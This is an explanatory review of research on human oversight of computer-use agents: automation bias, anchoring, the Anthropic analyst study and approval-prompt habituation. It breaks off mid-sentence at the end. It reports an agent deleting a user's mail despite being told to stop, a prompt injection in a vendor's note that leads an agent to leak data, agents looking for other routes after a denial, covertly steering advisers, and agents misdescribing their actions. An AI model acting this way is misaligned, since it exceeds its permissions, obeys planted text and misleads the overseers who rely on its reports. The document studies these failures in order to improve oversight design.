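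Psychologists have found that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read, which they call the generation effect. A passenger who rebooks a flight by hand works through the options, and so remembers more of the detail than one who only reads an agent's conclusion.

Users also look at less information. When an agent is usually right, its user has little reason to open the airline's page, and the chat summary contains only what the model included.

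All three parts of situation awareness then weaken. The passenger may not know which day the new booking is for, that accepting it ended their right to a full refund, or that the airline will drop the seat-fee claim unless they send a receipt by Friday.

None of this causes harm until the agent fails. Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, distinguishes two difficulties people then face: detecting the failure and working out what state the system is in. If the agent stops halfway with an error message, the passenger can easily detect the failure but still has to find out whether the old booking exists. That might take ten minutes, or they might guess wrong and change a booking that the agent has already changed.

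Automation could also raise people's awareness of the situation by freeing attention that they then spend on understanding it, and some experiments have found such a rise. According to Endsley, the benefit tends to disappear once people have a second task. People mostly delegate office work to do something else, so computer-use agents seem more likely to reduce awareness than to raise it.

### The navigation experiment

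The classic test of this problem is Endsley and Kiris (1995), *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions from stored knowledge, and compared levels of operator control. Then the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves.

After the failure, people took longer to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness was low. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback people received, and concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their results also suggested that a medium level of automation might be the best compromise.

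This fits the mechanism well, though it doesn't establish every link. Low awareness and slow decisions appeared together, which could mean that low awareness slowed the decisions, or that passive work made people slower in general. The harm was also a delay, which matters a great deal in a vehicle but much less in a refund claim.

### What 18 experiments add up to

By 2014, individual experiments had produced mixed results. That year, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. According to this hypothesis, more automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

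The experiments measured very different outcomes, such as how quickly people found a fault, how many correct decisions they made, or how far a process strayed from its target, and few reported effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues therefore used only the order of the results within each experiment. They ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

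Tau is calculated by comparing every possible pair of conditions to see whether the more automated one scored higher. Tau is 1 if it scored higher in every pair, −1 if it scored lower in every pair, and 0 if the two kinds of pair are equal in number.

Onnasch and colleagues treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which complicates the calculation slightly. Suppose people do better with high automation than with medium or low, and medium and low tie. Two of the three pairs agree and none disagrees, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Under the square root, 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 is the number that differ in performance.

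The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Outcome | Average tau with degree of automation | Experiments | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | +0.509 | 16 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance, after it stops | −0.337 | 9 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.294 | 11 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.242 | 12 | 0.056 |

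The negative tau for workload means that people felt less loaded with more automation, but it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Results also varied widely across the experiments. Workload fell with automation in six, rose sharply in two and showed no relationship in four.

Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.337 means that people recovered worse with more automation in about two out of three pairs, not that they did a third worse. An experiment in which automation delayed recovery by two seconds can count as much as one in which it delayed recovery by two minutes, so nobody can use these figures to calculate how many errors a permission setting will cause.

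The result for routine performance is solid, but the two results that matter most for the out-of-the-loop problem are weaker. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, barely changed in three and improved in one. Awareness fell in five of eleven and rose in two. Onnasch and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which check only for harm. That is defensible because they had predicted harm, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 and 0.10, and neither result would be significant. Their conclusion that the results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack effect is too strong.

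Onnasch and colleagues' most useful finding for designers is that the harm begins when automation goes beyond gathering and analysing information and helps to choose an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, much stronger correlations than in the full set. They attribute this to the generation effect, in which people keep a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves than when the machine chooses. They recommend that people keep some part in both choosing and carrying out actions where recovery is a serious concern.

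The explanation is plausible and the −0.90 is striking, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery. Manzey and Onnasch, who wrote the meta-analysis with two others, worked on both of those experiments. The boundary is therefore a good hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it so far.

If the boundary is real, it falls between listing options and recommending one, not between the three permission levels. An agent that lists the later flights and their arrival times is on the safe side, but one that recommends the 14:10 has already started to choose, even if it cannot click anything. A designer who wants passengers to keep understanding their options would have to remove the recommendation, because no permission setting removes it.

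In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues also found no degree of automation below which people gain the benefits without the costs. They concluded that each increase in automation seems to add some risk to recovery when the automation fails.

### Air traffic conflicts

A larger experiment from the University of Western Australia supports part of this account. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic. Half the students used one aid and half used another. Both aids dealt with conflicts, pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

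The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and left the student to judge which needed action. The higher-degree aid resolved conflicts itself by ordering one aircraft to climb. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total, and the aid missed six of them. The display gave no warning of these failures and still showed the automation as active, so the student had to spot each missed pair on the map.

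Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. The share of these conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.14), so the experiment did not show that more automation made people more likely to miss the problem altogether.

However, students who used the lower-degree aid raised more false alarms, intervening on pairs that were never going to conflict. Similarly, users of an agent that leaves more judgement to them might sometimes overrule it when it is right.

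Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their experiment cannot show why the higher-degree group was slower. Some of their other results do not fit the usual explanation well. Students trusted the higher-degree aid much more, as expected, but when a student's trust rose above their own average, they became more likely to resolve the next missed conflict. In an earlier study, the same researchers had found that rising trust slowed people down. The result for workload was clearer. Across the two groups, for each point on a ten-point scale that a student's workload rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict.

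### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, as Griffiths and colleagues did. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the other four and found little sign of the predicted pattern. Only one of the four measured recovery after a failure, and it found that the degree of automation made no significant difference to how well air traffic controllers recovered.

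Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three used a manual version and three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through checklists. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close a second valve to isolate it.

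The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

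- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. The model predicts what happens when the support system itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. A more automated aid that keeps working may well help people deal with a fault elsewhere.
- The awareness questionnaire asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
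- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment could not show whether automation trades better routine work for worse recovery.

The most damaging objection is to the awareness measure. The mechanism requires awareness of the plant's changing state, and ratings of importance after the event are a poor substitute for that. Jamieson and Skraaning can fairly answer that the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues was generous in the other direction, since it counted following an aid's wrong advice as a sign of low awareness.

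The objection about the valve is weaker than it first appears. The stuck valve left the conditions for the next step unmet, so the procedure system could not continue. For the crew, the automation had stopped working. Endsley, who agrees with Wickens on the other four points, accepts this kind of failure as a realistic test.

As for the small number of crews, Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and reported a statistical power of 0.94, or a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The missing measure of routine work is a gap, but it does not explain why crews with more automation coped with the failure just as well.

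Endsley also cites accidents as evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. In a published list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, Endsley classed 58% as involving lost awareness or out-of-the-loop problems. These cases show that experienced pilots can fall out of the loop, but they cannot show that more automation makes accidents more likely, because the list leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident.

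The dispute remains open, and computer users partly resemble both the licensed operators and the students. An office worker usually knows the job they are delegating, as the operators did, but like the students they have had little or no training with the automation. They also probably don't have two colleagues watching the same screen. The nuclear result is a good reason to doubt that the effect is universal, but a weaker reason to expect that a lone user with an agent will avoid it.

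### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve grew into a broader one about what counts as automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argued that researchers had never properly defined the term. A definition limited to breakdowns inside the automation excludes some well-known air accidents, while one that covers any unwelcome surprise rules out almost nothing. They reviewed three aviation events and proposed a classification with three main types of failure.

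An *elementary* failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. In a *systemic* failure, the automation works as designed but something around it fails, as when a faulty sensor sends it false data. In an *interaction breakdown*, the design misleads people, for example by hiding which mode the system is in.

Computer-use agents can fail in all three ways. Misreading 14 May as 15 May is an elementary failure. The failure is systemic if the airline's page lists a seat that is no longer available and the agent plans the rest of the trip around it. The interaction has broken down if a passenger clicked "always allow" months ago and has forgotten that it covers refund claims, even though the agent did only what its settings permitted.

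The journal published fifteen commentaries on the article. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thought that human factors specialists should focus less on types of failure and more on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, because automation that works as designed can still lead to an accident. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed a second classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024). They held that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure, whatever its source. Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different types of failure.

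Loft, who worked on the air traffic experiment, raised a problem that matters more for agents. Experimenters usually scatter failures at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when. In real aviation and defence work, Loft has seen reliability vary with circumstances, and experienced people learn to predict where they will need to step in. Laboratory sessions also tend to include several failures. People often miss the first one and then get better at spotting the rest, so an average over six failures may understate the risk that someone whose agent fails once a month will miss the failure.

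According to Skraaning and Jamieson, none of the commentaries argued that the usual way of staging failures is realistic. This concession is notable because the field's main prediction is about what happens when automation fails.

### Whether the findings transfer to computer-use agents

The argument from control rooms to software depends on several premises, and they do not all hold equally well.

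**The person stops processing the information.** This also happens with computer-use agents, and probably more strongly than in the laboratory. Griffiths's students had the aircraft in front of them, but under all three permission levels an agent can do the reading and comparing by itself, and its user may be in another window or away from the computer. Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* that people become less able to take over from automation as it becomes more reliable, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. If that is right, the problem should get worse as agents become more reliable.

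**The person finds out that something has failed.** In the meta-analysis, return-to-manual performance meant how well people resumed the task after a complete breakdown. An agent that gets stuck at a login page is a fair equivalent, but with most of the worrying errors, the agent reports success. The silent failures in the air traffic experiment are a closer match, but even there the missed aircraft stayed visible on the map, and an alarm sounded if they came too close. If an agent never submits a refund claim, no alarm sounds, and the passenger may discover the failure weeks later, when the money has not arrived.

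The premise that the person has to take over quickly fails for most office work, although it is the one on which the experimental evidence is clearest. Endsley and Kiris found slower decisions, and Griffiths and colleagues found a delay of 12.1 seconds. A delay of that length is serious when aircraft are converging but makes no difference to a visa application. Speed does matter in some cases, such as when a person sees the agent about to email the wrong client, or during a sale of concert tickets. Otherwise, the harmful delay is the time between the error and its discovery. That can stretch to days, and we can learn little from the experiments described here about how long it lasts in such cases.

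**Lost awareness is hard to rebuild.** An aircraft keeps moving while its pilot works out what is going on. Awareness is much easier to recover with software, provided the user realizes they have missed something, because software usually keeps a record, such as a booking or sent emails, that they can check later. Records are less complete about why the agent made a choice. The airline's site will show that the user is booked on the 14:10 flight, but not that the agent never scrolled down to the 12:30, which may have sold out by the time anyone looks.

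**The failure does lasting harm.** A pilot cannot undo a collision, while a passenger may be able to cancel a wrong booking within 24 hours. Being able to undo an error reduces its harm but doesn't make it easier to notice, and there is often a deadline. If the passenger finds the wrong booking on the second day, it may be permanent. Payments and sent messages may not be reversible at all.

**The person can do the task by hand.** The students in the air traffic experiment practiced manually for half an hour just before they received the aid. Most people can rebook a flight without help, but fewer could take over a half-finished tax return in a program they have never used. The problem for those who couldn't is that they were never in the loop. People who once had the skill may also lose it over months of delegation, which an experiment lasting a few hours can't test.

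Agents' failures are in some ways more predictable than the random failures of laboratory automation. Some models in Artificial Analysis' office test got the same items wrong on every attempt, so a regular user could learn that an agent misreads a particular kind of spreadsheet and check those more carefully. But users need feedback to learn this, and a user who never discovers an error will conclude that the agent is reliable. A new version of the model may also make different errors.

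The prediction that holds up best for computer-use agents is the modest one that people will know less about a task an agent did for them than about one they did themselves, and will need time to catch up if they have to take over halfway. Each step leading to that outcome applies to office software at least as well as to a navigation task. How much it matters depends on the task. Catching up on a single booking means reading one page, while catching up on a 250-step job across several programs could take longer than doing it from scratch.

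Designers can also reasonably expect people to understand less of what is happening when the agent starts recommending than when it only collects and sorts information, but only two experiments on recovery support that boundary, so they should treat it as a hypothesis to test. The takeover times do not transfer to computer-use agents, and the ranking of the three levels by recovery time transfers only where a person has seconds to stop an action.

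These experiments did not establish that users will catch fewer of an agent's mistakes as its autonomy increases, although most people take that prediction from them. In the air traffic experiment, which comes closest to testing silent agent errors, the group with more automation was slower but resolved a similar share of the problems the automation had missed. Those students were watching the screen because an experimenter had asked them to, and an alarm alerted them when they had failed. Without that instruction and the alarm, people could catch a much smaller share of mistakes, but showing this would require studies of people supervising actual agents.

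## Suggestion-only: when the agent advises and the person acts

Suggestion-only looks like the safe choice because the agent can't change anything itself, so its mistakes do no harm until a person acts on them. Doing the work should also keep the person attentive and in practice.

A person can copy a flight number from a chat window without judging whether it is the right flight, so the case for suggestion-only agents can't assume that people have judged every action they perform. In most experiments on machine advice, the machine made a recommendation and the person pressed the button. People often pressed it even when the evidence in front of them showed that they shouldn't.

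### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A *commission error* is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

If the agent never mentions that the airline wants a receipt by Friday and the passenger misses the deadline, that may be an omission error. People also miss deadlines without an aid, so to attribute the error to the aid, an experimenter has to show that people without one miss fewer deadlines. If the agent recommends the 14:10 flight on the wrong day and the passenger clicks it with the date in plain view, that is a commission error.

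*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, following a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to press, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. All the students knew that the gauges and map were always right, and those with the aid also knew that it could make mistakes.

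Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. Errors were more common among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges, which suggests that people can doubt a machine and still leave the checking to it.

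The aid helped overall, as students with it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without. But the aid itself was right on 88, so a student who always obeyed it would have done about as well. Based on the figures in Skitka's report, the students correctly handled between five and six of the twelve events the aid got wrong but mishandled about five that it got right, so their supervision added almost nothing.

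The exact percentages won't transfer to office work, because the joystick required constant attention and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. A passenger choosing a flight can take as long as they like.

### Experienced people do it too

Professional pilots made a similar mistake in a more realistic simulator. According to Aviation Today, the warning display falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other fire indicators were available. The same pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared.

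*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Better agents may not solve this problem. The same review describes recruiters who, given a better AI, read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

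People generally intend to check an AI's answers. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people an AI's answers to questions about videos and asked how they would use the AI on a similar task. They chose "use with verification" in 58.7% of trials and full delegation in about 12%. The pilots would presumably have answered similarly.

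### How an early suggestion narrows the options

Even an acceptable suggestion can do harm if it stops the person from looking for a better option. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this in 1994 with airline pilots who had to replan a flight around bad weather. The planning tools ranged from one that let pilots sketch routes and see the consequences to one that recommended a route on its own. Pilots who got a recommendation explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept a poor route when the tool recommended it.

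The first number or proposal that people hear pulls their judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents, noting that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Expertise offers little protection. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience were swayed as much as undergraduates, but unlike the students, they mostly did not admit it.

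For the passenger, anchoring is one more reason not to look for a 12:30 flight that the agent missed.

### Anthropic's experiment with analysts

The best recent evidence comes from professionals working with an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In the full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect from data.

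*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which analysts each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommending whether to expand or end it. They had to make four decisions: how to measure yield, which statistical comparison to use, which farms to cover and how to weight them. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to give way if the data clearly pointed to the other.

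Analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference raised the chance that an analyst picked a given option from roughly 14% to 86%, the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

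When they explained their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Employers will therefore learn little by asking staff how much they relied on an agent.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure.

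One could fairly object that nobody in this experiment made a mistake. Both options were defensible, and a busy analyst who lets a competent assistant choose between them is behaving sensibly. By Skitka's definition, these were not commission errors. The results may even have been better for it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

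Real agents don't choose at random. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a hundred teams use the same agent, they may all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The study also has limits as a test of suggestion-only. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which probably made it more persuasive than usual. The analysts knew their methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The analysts made the decisions, but Claude Code also wrote the analysis code, and people who have to program their own choices may think harder about them.

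Other experiments have tested advice that steers people towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. Most people still called those advisers helpful. An agent that only gives advice can evidently do a lot of harm if someone other than the user controls the advice.

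### Whether a person improves on the machine

If people mostly follow advice, it is unclear what they add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is essentially suggestion-only.

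They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). On tasks where the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

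Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. On photographs of birds, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

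The studies in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of the AI in them was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data. As of October 2026, it covers 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experimenters test the AI by itself.

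As agents get better, a person's final say will lower accuracy on more tasks. People who treat suggestion-only as the cautious default tend to overlook this argument against it. The argument is weaker where the user knows things the agent doesn't, such as who lives in their house or how much they mind a late arrival. Average performance also isn't enough to decide whether a person should hold back an action whose rare failures are severe.

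### Remedies and what they cost

Telling people to check is the easiest remedy, but it does very little. Skitka's NASA report describes a follow-up with 144 students on the same kind of simulator. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference to the number of errors. Neither did having students work in pairs instead of alone, or training them that they *must* verify every instruction.

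Teaching people about automation bias worked better, but it reduced only one kind of error. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This makes sense because people can question a wrong instruction, but they have nothing to prompt them to check when an event goes unannounced.

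Holding people accountable has a mixed record. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

Explanations have a mixed record too. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this compares separate experiments that may have differed in other ways. The agent in Anthropic's experiment gave plenty of reasons, and the analysts repeated them.

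Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer deals with anchoring more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other designs that slow people down: making them wait for the answer and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. A company that judges its products by user satisfaction would probably remove the step of deciding first.

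Analysts who took a side before seeing the agent's advice still switched in most disagreements. They kept their own answer in 40% of disagreements, while analysts overall went against the agent in only 14% of decisions. Those with an early opinion may have been more confident to begin with, so the gap may overstate how much asking people to decide first would help.

An agent can also show evidence without recommending anything, as the lower-degree aid in the air traffic experiment nearly did. Students recovered faster with it but also had more false alarms.

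All these remedies take time. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals do a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less. Few people will accept that trade for every field in a form, so designers should save these remedies for important decisions.

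### A benefits form filled in two ways

Suppose a woman is applying for help with her rent on a form with forty questions. Under the rules in this invented example, she must list everyone living with her on the day she applies and average her earnings over the last two months. People who care for a relative get a supplement.

One agent fills in the form from her emails and last year's claim, and leaves her to submit it. It lists her son, who moved out in March, and averages a full year of payslips. It leaves the carer's section blank because no document mentions that she looks after her mother. She scrolls through the forty answers and clicks "Submit".

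She could have caught the mistake about her son, because she knows where he lives. She was unlikely to catch the earnings error, because the figure looks plausible and she never saw the rule. The blank section may have led to an omission error, because she might have claimed the supplement if she had worked through the questions herself.

A second agent fills in nothing and shows the relevant rule beside each question. She has to write down who lives with her, so she leaves her son out without having to catch a mistake. The rule about carers prompts her to claim the supplement, though she may still miss it if the agent fails to show that rule. She may also get the average wrong, which the first agent would have got right if it had used the right months. The form might take her an hour instead of ten minutes, and if she gives up halfway, she gets nothing, which is worse than the result of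 any of the first agent's errors.

Both agents are suggestion-only, because she performs the only action that has any effect. In the four-number notation, the first is (2, 2, 1, 0) and the second is about (2, 1, 0, 0). Both have the same permission setting, and nearly all the difference in what she notices comes from whether the box is empty or already filled when she sees it.

A better design would split the work between her and the agent, an approach associated with better results in the 2026 analysis. The agent fills in her name, address and bank details and does the arithmetic. It leaves the questions about her household, her caring responsibilities and any recent changes blank until she has answered them, then compares her answers with the documents and points out conflicts. She has to think about perhaps five questions instead of forty. The benefits office or the designer should choose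 those five, because an agent with no information that she is a carer has no basis for including a question about it.

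## Confirm-before-act: what an approval prompt catches

Confirm-before-act reduces the person's part to choosing "Allow" or "Deny". The case for it as a safeguard rests on four premises:

1. The prompt appears at the moment when something can go wrong.
2. The person reads it.
3. The person understands what will happen if they allow it.
4. The person refuses when they should.

A wrong action goes through if any one of these four fails, so prompts can miss most wrong actions even when each one usually holds. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, prompts would stop only 41% of wrong actions.

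### Prompts that never appear, or appear at the wrong step

Many people switch the prompts off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half the users of the command-line version have written standing permission rules, many broad enough to allow almost any command.

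Turning off approval prompts is a rational choice for someone who would otherwise face hundreds of them in a session, but it is risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of those 105, the agent had blanket approval.

Telling an agent to check first does not replace an approval prompt enforced by software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

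An enforced prompt can also come at a step that looks innocent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name is unremarkable. The request doesn't show that the file contains data the user said not to send, because the agent copied it there several steps earlier.

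Denying a request does not always prevent the unwanted result. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a denial. The user can therefore get a later prompt for a different action that would have the same result.

### Whether people read the prompt

People pay less attention to a prompt or warning the more often they see it, an effect known as *habituation*. The brain automatically compares what it sees with a stored model of earlier prompts and responds less if the two match.

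Security warnings in web browsers provide the longest record of how people treat such messages. Early laboratory studies suggested that users mostly ignored these warnings, but Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured over 25 million warnings in ordinary use of Chrome and Firefox and found that responses varied by warning type and browser. People clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing sites. When the warning was that a site's security certificate had failed a check, they clicked through 33.0% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

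Malware warnings were almost always right, while certificate warnings often appeared only because someone had set up a server badly. Chrome repeated its certificate warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the site. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the repetition made Chrome users more likely to click through, though they did not measure repeat visits. Their timing data are consistent with quick, shallow decisions. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds.

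Approval prompts for agents have more in common with the certificate warnings. They come often, and nearly all of them concern something harmless.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation over days and weeks. They first showed people warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell within each session and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week.

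They then ran a three-week test with 102 students, who had to download and rank phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging the user's credit card. At the start, students rejected 87% of these apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, far fewer than a busy agent can produce in an hour.

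Some of that decline may reflect learning rather than inattention, since students who installed a risky app found that nothing bad happened. Users of a mostly reliable agent also learn that approving an action usually does no harm. An earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (summarised by Vance and colleagues) isolates inattention better. After people had clicked through a rapid series of identical dialog boxes, the text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. An agent's prompts similarly keep the same box and buttons while the action inside changes.

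Prompts from other software add to the problem. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even though people can tell the two apart. Making warnings look or work differently from notifications reduces the effect. A prompt about a payment should therefore have a different design from one about opening a new tab.

### Whether people understand what they are allowing

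A user can read an approval prompt in full and still not know what it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

The agent's description of an action can also be wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents for *When Should Users Check?*, and the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one trip-planning task, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user who approves a flight because the agent's description shows the right date could still be booked on the wrong one.

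Hossain and colleagues tested how much better prompts help. They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed them one of four designs:

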